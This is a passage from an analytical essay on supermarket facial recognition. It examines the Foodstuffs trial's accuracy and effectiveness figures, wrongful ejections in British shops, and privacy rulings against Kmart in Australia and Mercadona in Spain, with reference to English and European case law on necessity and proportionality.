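| People whom staff asked to leave by mistake | 2 |

The first figure, 226 million scans, is little help in judging accuracy. It averages more than 42,000 scans per store per day, far more than a supermarket's daily customers, so the software must have scanned each visitor many times. Dividing the errors by 226 million would make almost any system look very accurate.

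Staff confirmed 69% of the alerts. The other 534 may not all have been false, since staff may have had no time to check some of them, but they show why the human check matters. Foodstuffs' general counsel said the company had "gotten it right over 98% of the time". He was presumably counting wrongful approaches rather than unconfirmed alerts.

O'Shea had already objected to this sort of counting when Foodstuffs published early results. The company reported one misidentification among 1,747 alerts, plus four cases in which staff established the customer's identity after speaking to them. O'Shea counted all five as mistakes and divided them by the roughly 875 people whom staff had approached. That gave one mistake in 175 approaches, about ten times the rate of one in 1,747 alerts. With the final count of nine, the rate is about one in 97 approaches.

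Even nine may be too low, because the stores kept poor records. The inquiry report, quoted in Sagen's guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, estimates that in up to 13 cases staff approached someone without the double check or discovered afterwards that they had the wrong person. In another 104 cases the notes were unclear. In 31 of these, staff had definitely approached the person but had not recorded whether the match was right.

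Sagen counts all 117 as potential failures, nearly 7% of alerts. This is an upper limit rather than an estimate, since many of the unclear notes probably describe correct matches. But the trial was partly meant to measure mistakes, so it should have been possible to count them.

Scarlatti attributed all nine wrongful approaches to failures in the human process. Two careful people should have caught each error, but this explanation understates the part played by the software, which first had to pick out the wrong person. According to Sagen, the inquiry criticised Foodstuffs for not checking the watchlists for poor images before launch, and found that this contributed to a serious misidentification.

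After two misidentifications, Foodstuffs raised the match threshold from 90% to 92.5%, as Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future* explains. The threshold is the minimum similarity between two faces that triggers an alert. The chance that a flagged person is actually on the watchlist also depends on the share of scanned shoppers who are on it, so an alert at 92.5% does not mean a 92.5% chance of a correct match. Because the threshold changed, the trial's error figures combine results from two settings. Foodstuffs has since raised the threshold to 93%.

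None of these figures measures how many people on the watchlists walked in without setting off an alert. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues raise the same problem about police use of the technology, where nobody can check whether the system missed anyone on a watchlist once officers have deleted it after an operation. A shop could test for such misses by adding volunteers to its watchlist and having them walk through the entrance on an ordinary busy day.

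### Whether serious incidents fell

Scarlatti estimated that facial recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour in the trial stores by 16%, or around 100 events. It attributed about half to staff approaching repeat offenders before they did more harm, and the rest to offenders staying away. This is much better evidence than a count of matches because it covers the harm itself and how the system reduced it.

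The 16% is an estimated reduction relative to what would have happened without the system. To use invented numbers, serious incidents might rise from 100 to 120 in the control stores and from 100 to 101 in the trial stores over the same period. The analyst assumes that the trial stores would also have reached 120 without the system, and so credits it with preventing 19 incidents, or about 16% of 120. Nobody can observe the prevented incidents, so the estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

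That assumption became weaker during the trial. According to Sagen, the control stores lost enthusiasm and stopped reporting regularly, and the comparison between two groups of stores became a non-random study of how outcomes changed over time. Sagen concludes that the trial failed to show the technology was necessary. The 16% estimate is less certain as a result, and it could be too low or too high. If staff in the control stores stopped logging incidents, those stores would appear to have fewer incidents than they did, and the estimate would be too low. It would be too high if the stores that kept reporting were the ones with the worst problems, or if Foodstuffs picked trial stores that had just had an unusually bad spell, since these would probably have improved anyway.

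The estimate of prevented incidents has also changed. In September 2024 it was 130, based on a comparison with earlier incident data, according to the company's release, which Scoop published as *Foodstuffs North Island's Facial Recognition Trial Ends With Early Results*. The final evaluation put it at around 100, and Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) now gives about 115.

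O'Shea doubted the early figure because Foodstuffs had reported only 130 incidents of assault or abuse in all its North Island stores between October 2023 and March 2024, and it seemed odd that 25 stores could have avoided the same number in six months. Foodstuffs refused to disclose how many incidents it had expected in the trial stores. If 100 events are 16% of the expected total, the evaluator expected about 600 in those 25 stores, so it must have counted much more than the company's crime statistics did. Most of the prevented events were probably verbal abuse and disorderly conduct. Foodstuffs recorded only 29 assaults across all its stores in the third quarter of 2023, so 25 stores could hardly have avoided close to 100.

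Webster's office found the system "effective at reducing harmful behaviour", especially serious violent incidents, and found that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. But MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025) notes that Webster did not regard effectiveness as enough to justify using the technology, and that he recommended independent evaluation of any future use. His own independence is open to some question, because his office had proposed the trial and helped design its safeguards. Still, the evidence probably supports a modest reduction in serious incidents, though its size is uncertain.

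The effect may have weakened since the trial. By the beginning of July 2026, the evaluator estimated that the system had prevented 369 serious incidents and reduced serious harmful behaviour by 13% since the trial began. Subtracting the 115 prevented during the trial leaves 254 over almost 22 months, or about 12 a month, compared with 16 a month during the trial. Perhaps offenders became less wary of the cameras, or the early months were unusually good. The same data shows a larger reduction, 31%, in people breaching trespass notices, as one would expect of a system that mainly recognises banned people.

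A shop's own figures also can't show where the offenders went. Foodstuffs South Island, a separate co-operative, ran a three-month trial in three Christchurch stores that ended in January 2026. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) records that incidents fell in the trial stores but rose in the co-operative's other stores nearby. The co-operative calls this "some displacement" and concludes that the technology is effective. It was effective for the staff of the three stores, but the overall benefit is the fall in incidents there minus the rise elsewhere. Displacement could also have distorted the North Island comparison, because any banned offenders who moved from trial stores to control stores would have made the gap between the two groups look larger than the true benefit.

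By comparison, some outcome claims that retailers repeat are very weak. Biometric Update's *Retailers attempt to bridge disconnect on facial recognition to fight theft* reports that Sainsbury's, the British supermarket chain, has noted that Facewatch is credited with reducing crime by up to 70% in other stores. "Up to" describes the best result, which could come from a single shop in an unusually good period. The New Zealand estimate, which involved a comparison group, is less than a quarter as large. Good evidence can also count against a retailer, as when Kind found that Kmart's system had done little to prevent refund fraud.

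### Who the errors fall on

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In the earlier example, one false alert per 10,000 entries gave about 100 false alerts. If half of the customers belonged to a group whose rate was three times that of the other half, that group would receive about 75 of those alerts, and the average would be unchanged.

Webster's office could not be "completely confident" that the technology treated Māori and Pacific people fairly, because the trial software came from overseas and its developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population. Simpson Grierson reports that the software had been trained on similar groups in Australia, which reduced the risk of unfair treatment. IAPP reported that the office's Māori Reference Panel still opposed using facial recognition in supermarkets, partly because it could disproportionately harm Māori customers.

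The trial could have provided evidence on this question, but Foodstuffs collected no data on the ethnicity of the people it misidentified, citing privacy. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori data ethicist, told O'Shea that staff could have noted their impression without asking anyone. Even with complete notes, nine people would have been too few to establish a pattern. The best-known of the nine is a Māori woman whom staff ordered out of a Rotorua supermarket even though she showed identification. She took a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal in December 2024, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025). Webster now expects Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affects the accuracy of matches and the way staff respond.

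Laboratory tests are better suited to measuring such differences, because the testers know who is in every photograph. In October 2025 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, reported on the algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory searched for people who were in the test database to measure how often the software misses someone, and for people who were not to measure how often it produces a false match. It compared the results between demographic groups (NPL, 2025). The Home Office published a summary on 4 December as *Independent Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). According to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026), the Home Office has acknowledged that facial recognition cameras are more likely to misidentify black and Asian people than white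 people, and women than men.

These results don't transfer directly to a shop, which may use different software on poorer images. Oswald and colleagues note that police forces rely on a 2023 laboratory evaluation of a live system, which found no statistically significant differences at a similarity threshold of 0.6. A force or shop that sets a lower threshold can't rely on that finding. The most useful evidence would be a test of the shop's own software, at the threshold it uses, on people like its customers.

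### Wrongful stops in British shops

In early 2026, three staff at a Sainsbury's in south London made Warren Rajah abandon his shopping and leave because they believed the shop's Facewatch system had flagged him. Facewatch later confirmed that it had no alert or record relating to him, according to Digital Watch's *Sainsbury's ejects shopper after facial recognition misidentification*. *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that Sainsbury's blamed human error and offered him a £75 voucher.

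Carroll describes another case from February 2026, in which security staff at a Home Bargains store wrongly identified Ian Clayton, 67, and asked him to leave. Retail Gazette reported in May that other shoppers had discovered that someone had wrongly linked them to an earlier incident. In such a case the software can match the face correctly even though the person should never have been on the watchlist, and a second member of staff comparing the two photographs would confirm the match.

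Press reports can't establish how common these cases are, because they include only people whose complaints reached a journalist. They do show that a shop can throw out an innocent person without the software making a mistake. Better matching would not have helped Rajah, and his case wouldn't appear in a count of false alerts, because there was no alert about him.

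## Less intrusive alternatives: the Kmart ruling

A shop can break the law by using facial recognition, even with good evidence that it helps, if a less intrusive measure would have dealt with the problem. This was Kmart's main difficulty. In a determination on 26 August 2025 ([2025] AICmr 155), Kind found that the chain had unlawfully collected its customers' face templates. She decided the case without a hearing, after sending Kmart a preliminary view in February and reading its reply. Her reasons are in numbered paragraphs and easy to follow, but they are harder to check because her office blacked out nearly every figure in the public version.

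### The fraud and the two scans

Kmart was worried about refund fraud in which someone takes an item off the shelf, carries it to the returns counter and asks for their money back. Until August 2024 Kmart usually accepted change-of-mind returns without proof of purchase, which made this easier.

Kmart had between 214 and 303 stores during the period and tried facial recognition in 28 of them, in every state and territory except Tasmania and the Northern Territory. One store started on 22 June 2020. The other 27 started between 27 July and 22 December 2021, so most had used the system for less than a year when Kmart stopped on 15 July 2022, days after the regulator began investigating.

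Staff could check a customer's entrance footage on four grounds. Two were a missing receipt and a place on the watchlist, and Kind's office redacted the others. The public version also omits what staff were looking for, but presumably they wanted to see whether the customer had come in carrying the item.

Kmart couldn't tell at the entrance who would later ask for a refund, so it also kept templates of people who bought something and left. Few of them can have known about the technology. Kmart told staff in a guide never to discuss it with customers, and Kind thought it unlikely that the first five stores had any sign mentioning it before October 2021.

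### Keeping the tool out of the aim

Kmart relied on the exception for unlawful activity, and Kind accepted that the company had reason to suspect refund fraud. The harder question was whether collecting face data was necessary for Kmart to take "appropriate action".

Kmart described its action in three steps. When a refund looked suspicious, staff would check something about the customer (redacted), find out whether the customer was on the watchlist, and then decide whether to pay. Kind had used almost the same description in her preliminary view, but she changed her mind in paragraphs 76 to 78. She decided that the first two steps were a method of investigating fraud, and that this method depended on the face databases. If the action is defined as checking a face against a watchlist, then face data is necessary by definition and no alternative can be adequate. In the library example, this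 would be like describing the director's aim as "searching bags" and then asking whether the guard needs to search bags.

Only the third step, deciding whether to give the refund, remained. In paragraph 79 Kind described the action as detecting and preventing fraudulent returns by working out whether a customer was trying to return something they had not bought.

The Privacy Commissioner's version of Kmart's aim covers one type of fraud and leaves out shoplifting in general, so it is narrower than the "all retail crime" she wanted in the Bunnings case. She accepted a narrow aim, but not a description of the company's response that already included the technology. This is a better rule than insisting on a broad aim, because a company often has a specific problem, and the rule still leaves room for other solutions.

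The then Head of Central Operations, who sponsored the trial, also said that facial recognition gave staff the confidence to refuse a refund and made customers less likely to turn aggressive, because the check was quick and staff had evidence to rely on. Kind described these effects as conveniences and benefits of the system and did not count them as appropriate actions (paragraphs 80 and 81). This left staff safety outside the aim, so an alternative could later qualify even if it protected staff less well than facial recognition did.

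### A partly suitable system

Kind accepted that Kmart's executive sincerely believed in the system, and that a belief can be reasonable without proof of results. Kmart had planned to review the system after 12 months of continuous use, but said that lockdowns, masks, and inconsistent use and reporting by stores had disrupted this plan.

Kmart told the regulator about five ways people commit refund fraud without an acceptable receipt. Kind thought facial recognition was unsuitable for two of them and more suitable for the other three. Kmart's own staff guides included warnings about its limits even for those three, and she expected one of these limits to affect many customers. Her office redacted all five techniques and all the warnings. If staff were checking whether a customer had brought an item into the shop, an ordinary shopping bag would be an obvious problem, because the item could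 have been inside it.

She concluded in paragraph 99 that the system was, at best, "partially suitable". That was enough for her to go on to consider alternatives, since a measure can help with a problem without solving all of it. But she found no evidence that Kmart had considered the system's practical limits when it decided it needed the system.

Her other reason was that the number and value of fraudulent refunds the system prevented were "small" (paragraph 133). Kmart had recorded both figures for the 28 stores in 2021 and 2022, but they are redacted, as is the average value per store. Kmart replied that stores had used the system properly only in the last three or four months, so she looked separately at the value of refunds prevented during 2022. Her finding is also redacted, but it evidently did not change her view.

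One of Kind's comparisons is open to question because it set the fraud prevented in the 28 stores against an estimate of fraud based on figures for the whole Kmart network. Suppose refund fraud cost 300 stores A$100,000 each a year, or A$30 million in total. A system that halved the fraud in 28 of those stores for eight months would save about A$930,000. That is only 3% of the national total, even though the system did very well where it was running. Kind acknowledged that this was a pilot in a few stores. She also had the per-store figure, which may have been low by any standard, though nobody outside the case can tell.

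### Whether an alternative has to work equally well

In paragraph 82 of the Kmart ruling, Kind took "necessary" to mean more than convenient but short of essential, as the tribunal later did in the Bunnings case. The ruling therefore doesn't depend on the definition the tribunal rejected.

Kmart argued that another method should count as an alternative only if it was "obvious and compelling", meaning reasonably practicable and equally effective. The phrase comes from Australian constitutional law, where the High Court uses it to decide whether a statute restricts political communication more than it needs to. The court's judges are wary of telling an elected parliament that it should have chosen another policy. A retailer choosing security equipment has a weaker claim to such deference, and Kind noted that her case was about the business practices of commercial companies.

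She agreed that practicality and effectiveness matter, and that a company may consider cost and the burden on staff and customers. But she rejected equal effectiveness as the test (paragraph 107) and asked whether Kmart should have considered less intrusive methods that it could have used practically and effectively.

Her next reason was that shops combine guards, cameras, tags, signs, lighting and store layout, so it is hard to isolate what each one contributes. Information Age reports, for example, that the new Bunnings rollout will use face scanning alongside the company's existing CCTV, security guards, licence plate recognition and body-worn cameras, and that Bunnings plans entry and exit gates at 70 sites this financial year.

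A scanner also adds less when other measures are already in place. Suppose a store has 100 attempted refund frauds a year and a scanner stops half of the attempts that reach it. On its own, it would stop 50. If a receipt rule already stops 50 and trained staff stop another 20, only 30 reach the scanner and it stops 15. The store scans the same number of customers either way. A fair comparison is therefore between the other measures together and those same measures plus facial recognition, but Kmart was asking for the scanner to be compared with each of the others alone.

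An equal-effectiveness test also tends to favour the most intrusive tool, which is often effective because it covers so many people. In a passage of the Bunnings decision that OAIC quotes in its guide, the tribunal said the system worked because it could survey the face of nearly everyone who entered. A measure that leaves most customers alone would not be as effective.

But Kmart also had a point. If a less effective alternative can rule out a more effective tool, someone has to say how much less effective it may be. Otherwise, a regulator could tell a shop to put up with almost any amount of crime, as long as some milder measure prevented a bit of it. Kind set a minimum with the words "practically and effectively" but did not say where it lies.

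Squire Patton Boggs read the tribunal's Bunnings decision as more flexible than the regulator's position on whether other measures can achieve the same outcome. The regulator still rejects the equal-effectiveness test in its July 2026 guide, so the disagreement is unresolved.

### "Necessary" in Spain and in EU law

European courts word the necessity test more strictly than Australia does, but some of their versions of the test are closer to Kmart's position on alternatives than to Kind's.

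The European Court of Human Rights gave the loosest of these definitions of "necessary" in *Handyside*, where it said the word does not mean indispensable but is less flexible than words such as "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable". That is close to the Australian meaning. The court also leaves national authorities some latitude. In *Breyer v Germany* (2020), for example, it found no violation in a law requiring phone companies to collect and store subscribers' details, because it thought the intrusion limited and the safeguards and independent supervision adequate. The full title of a Brussels Privacy Hub working paper on the case, *Adding and Removing Elements of the Proportionality and Necessity Test* (2021), includes the words "to Achieve Desired Outcomes", which suggests a more critical view of the judges' reasoning.

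Spain's Constitutional Court asks whether a more moderate measure could achieve the purpose equally effectively. In a 2000 judgment, it allowed an employer's use of hidden cameras above the tills to watch cashiers suspected of stealing, partly because the cameras covered only the tills and ran for a limited time. Kmart's argument about equal effectiveness would have been fairly conventional in that court, but its cameras captured every customer at the door.

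The EU's Court of Justice uses the strictest wording. Limits on the protection of personal data must be "strictly necessary", and a company can rely on its legitimate interests only if no less restrictive means would reasonably work as effectively. In 2019 the court applied this to CCTV in the shared areas of a Romanian apartment block. The owners had already tried an intercom and magnetic cards, but these had not been enough. The court added that they should consider whether the cameras could run only at night or outside working hours.

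A measure can therefore be "strictly necessary" even when a milder option exists. If that option is clearly weaker, European law mostly leaves it to the last step, which weighs the extra benefit of the intrusive tool against the extra intrusion. Kind considers some of this earlier, under alternatives. The result should often be the same, provided the last step is a real test. Under the Romanian case, a smaller version of the same tool also counts as an alternative.

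New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code lets an organisation run a limited trial before the necessity requirement applies, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Australia's Privacy Act gave Kmart no such allowance for its pilot.

### The alternatives and Kmart's answers

Kind went through the other options in paragraphs 109 to 124. Kmart's responses varied a good deal in strength.

| Alternative | Kmart's answer | Kind's reply |
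|---|---|---|
| A method Kmart already had for doubtful refunds (redacted) | Impractical: it hurt the customer experience, agitated some customers and distracted staff | Perhaps slower, but still available |
| Two other methods already in use (both redacted) | Ineffective compared with facial recognition | Perhaps weaker, but less intrusive |
| More loss-prevention staff, up to one in every store, and training for other staff | No answer in the published text | Open to Kmart, though staff might have to escalate fewer cases |
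| A returns counter at the entrance or facing outwards | No answer in the published text | Customers would have less chance to pick up goods inside and "return" them |
| Radio-frequency (RFID) tags, which can trigger an alarm when unpaid goods leave | No answer in the published text | Could work together with the relocated counter |
| Proof of purchase and photo ID | Hurts the customer experience; leads to more abuse; stops less fraud | Relevant, but the option is still practicable |

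The counter at the entrance is the neatest idea, because it removes the opportunity for the fraud without identifying anyone. A thief could still carry goods out past the checkouts and then join the queue outside, so Kind paired the counter with tags. She gave no costs for rebuilding the entrances of up to 303 stores, some of which may not have had the space. She claimed only that the combination "may have been" effective.

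A company relying on the exception has to justify its own belief, so Kmart needed grounds for its belief. Kind could suggest a new store layout without testing it because she didn't have to prove that an entrance counter would work, only that a reasonable company would have looked into it before scanning everyone. In paragraph 128 she found that alternatives were available and that Kmart had "insufficiently explored" them. Kmart had no prior assessment to show otherwise.

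Kmart's argument against requiring receipts became much weaker when it adopted the policy itself. From 1 August 2024 it required adequate proof of purchase for change-of-mind returns, partly to reduce refund fraud without facial recognition. The executive still thought the scanner would do more. A receipt rule has gaps, but as Kind pointed out, so did the scanner, and a shop could cover some gaps by combining methods.

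Asking for ID is also an intrusion. Kind's version would let Kmart record the details and check them against earlier refund requests, which would also create a database. But it would affect far fewer people. If 2,000 people visit a store in a day and 40 ask for refunds, at most 40 have to show ID, and they know it is happening.

Scanning faces only at the returns counter and comparing them with the watchlist deserved more attention as an alternative. Kmart would have lost the footage search, which required everyone's template from the entrance, but it could still have recognised suspected repeat fraudsters. Customers at the counter are already talking to staff, so Kmart could conceivably have asked for their consent. Kind treated the scans at the entrance and the counter as one continuous course of action and did not rule separately on the counter scans. In its guide, published a year later,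 the OAIC does tell shops to consider using the technology only in particular parts of a store.

Cost complicates the question of alternatives. Kind, writing about the ruling on her office's website, asked whether a given system is a "technology of convenience", used because it is cheaper than employing people. Yet she accepts that cost affects whether an alternative is practical. Suppose a loss-prevention officer costs a store A$80,000 a year. If refund fraud costs it A$300,000, hiring the officer is an obvious thing to try. If the fraud costs A$30,000, the officer would cost more than the fraud, but it would also be hard to argue that such a small loss justifies scanning every visitor. The difficult cases are in between, where extra staff cost too much but a cheap scanner would pay for itself. Kmart might have been one of them, but the redactions make it impossible to say.

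### When the milder option is worse for staff

The executive said that since the change to the receipt rule, significantly more customers had become aggressive, abusive or threatening when they asked for refunds. If that is right, an alternative that intrudes less on customers' privacy exposes staff to more abuse.

Kind replied that she did not want to play down the effect on staff, but that refusing refunds can cause difficult encounters whatever method a shop uses, including facial recognition. She added that her remit was the Privacy Act, not Kmart's duties as an employer. In her view, a shop that changes its refund rules should review its safety measures at the same time, and an outward-facing counter would reduce the staff's role in detecting fraud and refusing refunds.

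The first reply is weak because, even if both methods can lead to abuse, one can lead to much more of it. A receipt rule also affects honest customers who have lost their receipts, so it probably leads to more refusals than a system aimed at suspects. The point about her remit is only partly right, because her role under the Act includes balancing privacy against the interests of organisations in carrying out their activities, and keeping staff safe is surely one of those interests. Her other two replies are more useful because they treat the abuse as something a better alternative could reduce.

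Suppose a store has 500,000 visits a year, and its staff face 20 abusive incidents over refunds with a receipt rule and 10 with facial recognition. If the only question is which measure is less intrusive, the store should use the receipt rule, and the ten extra incidents don't count. It would be better to count them when asking whether the receipt rule is practical. Paragraph 107 of Kind's ruling allows this, because it lists the burden on staff among the things a company may consider. If the ten incidents are mostly people shouting, the receipt rule is still workable, perhaps with a second employee at the counter. If they are assaults, and redesigning the counter doesn't help, the receipt rule is not a real alternative. The shop would still have to show that preventing ten assaults justifies 500,000 scans.

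Kmart's evidence fell well short of that. The published decision contains the executive's statement but no count of incidents before and after the change. Kmart also made the change two years after switching the system off, so the rise in abuse cannot have been a reason for using it. A retailer that tried the receipt rule first and logged what happened would have a far stronger case.

It also isn't clear that Kmart's system would have spared staff the confrontation. In the Bunnings case, according to OHS Reps' *Bunnings wins appeal to use facial recognition*, the tribunal accepted that approaching a high-risk person on arrival was safer than challenging someone already holding stolen goods. Kmart's system notified the employee at the returns counter when the customer was already there with the item, and the employee still had to refuse the refund. Better evidence might have calmed some customers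 and enraged others, because the refusal would have amounted to an accusation.

### The finding on balance

In paragraphs 129 to 137, Kind weighed the benefits against the intrusion. Kmart had scanned everyone who entered, whatever their age or behaviour. It had no record of how many people that was, but Kind put the number at potentially tens or even hundreds of thousands. Kmart argued that the intrusion was limited because of its data retention period, its security measures and the low likelihood of harm.

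Kind answered that the collection was indiscriminate. She listed the general risks of the technology, including commercial surveillance, discrimination and wrongful arrest, and mentioned that people on the watchlist might not have done what Kmart suspected. She said little about how much Kmart's particular safeguards reduced those risks. That omission seems open to challenge after the Bunnings decision, because the tribunal there gave real weight to design. But Kmart's design was less protective than Bunnings'. Kmart kept everyone's template for longer and told the regulator that a shorter period was not enough for detecting fraud.

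She weighed this against the small value of the fraud prevented, which she also called minimal next to Kmart's revenue of A$9.2 billion in the 2020 financial year. Revenue is an odd yardstick because almost any loss is minimal beside A$9.2 billion. A national chain would struggle to justify the same scanner that an independent shop with the same losses might defend. It is fair to expect more of a large company because it can afford more alternatives, but its size doesn't change how much harm the fraud does. The estimated cost of the fraud would be a better measure, but it is redacted both in dollars and as a share of revenue.

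The rest of the argument does not depend on the revenue figure. The system dealt with part of one kind of fraud, worked imperfectly even there, and required scanning every visitor's face. Kind held that Kmart could not reasonably have believed this was proportionate. She based this finding on the system's known limits as well as its results, because the results were available only afterwards.

Kmart has asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to reconsider the ruling. Panichi (2025), in *Australia's Kmart appeals regulator's finding that its FRT use violated privacy laws*, reported that the tribunal heard during the Bunnings hearing in October 2025 that Kmart wanted its case to wait until that one was over. The OAIC expects hearings in early 2027. Kmart can now argue that its view only had to be reasonably open to it, which helps most on the question of balance. It will find it harder to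 rely on the facts that helped Bunnings, because its system targeted refund fraud and the violence in its evidence mostly resulted from refusing refunds.

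## Balancing a shop's gain against scanning everyone: the Mercadona ruling

Mercadona, Spain's largest supermarket chain, had a more defensible watchlist than Bunnings or Kmart because its staff did not choose the names. The system looked for people whom a criminal court had convicted over an incident in a Mercadona shop or ordered to stay away, so a judge had heard the evidence against each of them. The AEPD still fined the chain €3.15 million, and most of the legal problems concerned the customers who were not on the list.

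### The pilot and the two decisions against it

Mercadona gave the AEPD initial information about the project in late 2019, and the agency replied with "various reservations", according to Noudiari's *Protección de Datos investiga a Mercadona por su sistema de detección facial*. Mercadona still announced the launch on 1 July 2020. The agency opened an investigation after seeing the news coverage.

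Mercadona had also asked a criminal court for permission. Judges in Barcelona had convicted a group of people of robbery with violence and banned them from the supermarket for two years, and Mercadona wanted to enforce the ban with facial recognition. According to *Preventive processing of biometric data*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, Mercadona argued that employees could not identify the offenders by eye and that earlier measures had failed. It said the system would check each customer within 0.3 seconds and store nothing about people without a conviction, so there would be "no processing of personal biometric data in general".

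That last claim can't be right, because the software has to compute a template of a stranger's face to determine that it matches no one on file. Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer (2022) also argue, in *Límites y garantías constitucionales frente a la identificación biométrica*, that a comparison is still processing even when it takes less than a second and finds no match.

The lower court refused permission, and in February 2021 the Barcelona Provincial Court dismissed Mercadona's appeal. It thought that customers could hardly give valid consent when the company had so much more bargaining power. It also found that the measure was not proportionate, necessary or appropriate, and that it would violate the rights of all the supermarket's customers as well as those of the offenders.

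The AEPD reached much the same view of the whole pilot in its July 2021 decision, PS/00120/2021. Of the €3.15 million fine, €2 million was for handling biometric data without a lawful basis or an available exception, according to Taylor Wessing's *Spanish supervisory authority's approach to biometrics*. The rest covered other breaches, such as telling customers too little, collecting more data than necessary and leaving employees out of the impact assessment. Mercadona received the standard 20% reduction for paying voluntarily.

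Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer object to ending cases this way because they think that weighing fundamental rights is a job for judges, and that companies sometimes pay the regulator because they feel intimidated. Their objection is weaker here because judges had considered the same technology five months earlier and reached the same conclusion.

### Why the two exceptions failed

Article 9 of the GDPR allows an organisation to use biometric data where this is necessary to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. Hunton reports that the AEPD found that neither this nor any other Article 9 exception applied to Mercadona, although the company was enforcing a court's ban. Mercadona had already won its claim against the robbers, but the system also needed biometric templates of shoppers against whom the company had no claim. Even a generous reading of the exception would have covered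 only the people on the watchlist.

Mercadona also relied on the public interest. It argued that it was cooperating in carrying out court judgments, as Article 118 of the Spanish constitution obliges everyone to do.

According to Taylor Wessing, the AEPD requires more than an important purpose before anyone can use the exception for substantial public interest. A statute must name the interest, state when it can limit people's data rights, give rules precise enough for people to foresee the consequences, and contain safeguards. Companies have cited laws on private security and money laundering to the agency, but none of those laws met these conditions. A general duty to respect court judgments is much vaguer than those laws and includes no rules on scanning faces.

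The agency's strictness had a precedent in a 2019 ruling by Spain's Constitutional Court, which struck down a provision letting political parties collect data on people's political opinions. Parliament had invoked the public interest without specifying what that interest was. The court held that this left the parties to set the limits of a fundamental right, which only parliament may do. By the same reasoning, a supermarket could hardly set those limits itself without any statute.

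Australia's parliament wrote an exception for unlawful activity that private companies can use, and the UK's listed preventing unlawful acts as a qualifying purpose. Spain's parliament had done neither for shops, so the pilot would have been unlawful there even if the balance had favoured it. Mercadona's defeat therefore does not show that Spanish authorities value privacy more highly than Australian ones do.

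### Whose interest the system served

The Provincial Court found that Mercadona's aim was to secure its own premises, which it classed as a private interest. Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer agree, calling it a private interest disguised as a public one. They add that this interest could not outweigh shoppers' fundamental rights.

Calling Mercadona's gain a commercial interest seems too simple. The robbers in the Barcelona case had used violence against people, and some of the restraining orders followed assaults on employees. A cashier's interest in not meeting her attacker again is more than her employer's commercial interest, and other customers share some of it. The label fits Kmart's refund losses much better, because hardly anyone outside the company bore them.

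The AEPD had also blurred this distinction. Its guidance treats ordinary security cameras as serving the public interest, even when they guard a private garage. Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer call this "aberrant" and suspect that it misled Mercadona's lawyers. They think the company should have relied on its legitimate interests, a more accurate description of why a shop watches its doors. But that would have helped only with Article 6. Article 9 has no exception for a business's legitimate interests, so Mercadona would still have lost.

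The better reason for separating public from private interests is that a legislature that weighs them and permits face scanning has to answer to the people it exposes, while a supermarket answers mainly to its owners and the customers who stay. This is a reason to require a statute or a strict outside check when a shop wants to scan faces, but not to give little weight to the safety of its staff.

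### Why the children and the staff mattered

According to Hunton's summary, the cameras captured everyone who came in, including children and Mercadona's employees. Neither group had anything to do with the court orders. Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer explain that a company needs a legal ground for each group of people whose data it uses, and that Mercadona never asked what its ground was for using the general public's data. They treat employees as another separate group.

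The GDPR gives children special protection because they are less likely to understand what happens to their data. A six-year-old in a supermarket also has no choice about being there. The argument that shoppers accept the cameras by walking past a sign is weak even for adults, and it makes almost no sense for a child that age.

Employees can't avoid the cameras either, and the cameras scan them far more often. The system would scan an employee 440 times a year if she worked 220 shifts and passed the entrance camera twice on each, compared with 52 times for a customer who shops once a week. Because all 440 scans are of the same person, adding them up doesn't depend on whether slight intrusions on different people can be added together.

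### Whether slight intrusions add up

The Barcelona judges held the number of uninvolved people against the system. Kind did the same in both of her cases, and in Kmart's she called the collection indiscriminate. The English Court of Appeal took a different view in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020).

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over two occasions when he was near their cameras. The Court of Appeal's press summary estimates that the force scanned about 500,000 faces over 50 deployments, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Bridges was not on a watchlist, and the software deleted his facial template almost immediately. The first deployment he challenged led to two arrests. The second, at a defence exhibition, identified someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event the year before.

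Bridges lost on proportionality but won the case on other grounds, chiefly that the police had no clear rules about whom to put on a watchlist or where to use the cameras. His lawyers argued that the court should count the effect on everybody scanned, and the judges refused. They considered the impact negligible for Bridges and for every other passer-by, and held that a very slight impact does not become weightier because other people experience it too. Proportionality was a matter of judgement, they said, and "not a question of simple multiplication".

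The idea behind this is sound. If a signal failure delays a million commuters by one minute each, they lose nearly two years in total, but nobody would say that is as bad as locking up one person for two years. No single commuter has much to complain about, and adding up their minutes doesn't change that.

But the court weighed the benefit to the whole community against the intrusion on one man's privacy. A shop that reasoned this way could easily justify scanning its customers, because its case usually depends on adding up small losses. One stolen cheese is a trivial loss to a supermarket chain, and theft becomes a serious problem only when the chain counts thousands of them together. If small thefts are added up, there should be some explanation for not adding up small intrusions too.

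The number of people scanned also matters even if slight intrusions don't add up. Most scans have no consequence, but a few end with an innocent person in trouble. If that happens once in a million entries, a chain with 50 million entries a year will wrongly confront about 50 people. The expected number of these serious harms grows in proportion to the number of entries.

Some effects arise only when scanning is widespread. One camera at one exhibition leaves people free to go unrecorded almost everywhere else, but if most supermarkets scan, many people can't buy food without a face check. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a police search for terrorist "sleepers" after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The police had collected records on millions of people and filtered them by details such as age, studies and country of origin. The court held that an interference is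 more serious when it affects many people who have given no cause for suspicion, which is nearly the opposite of the English view.

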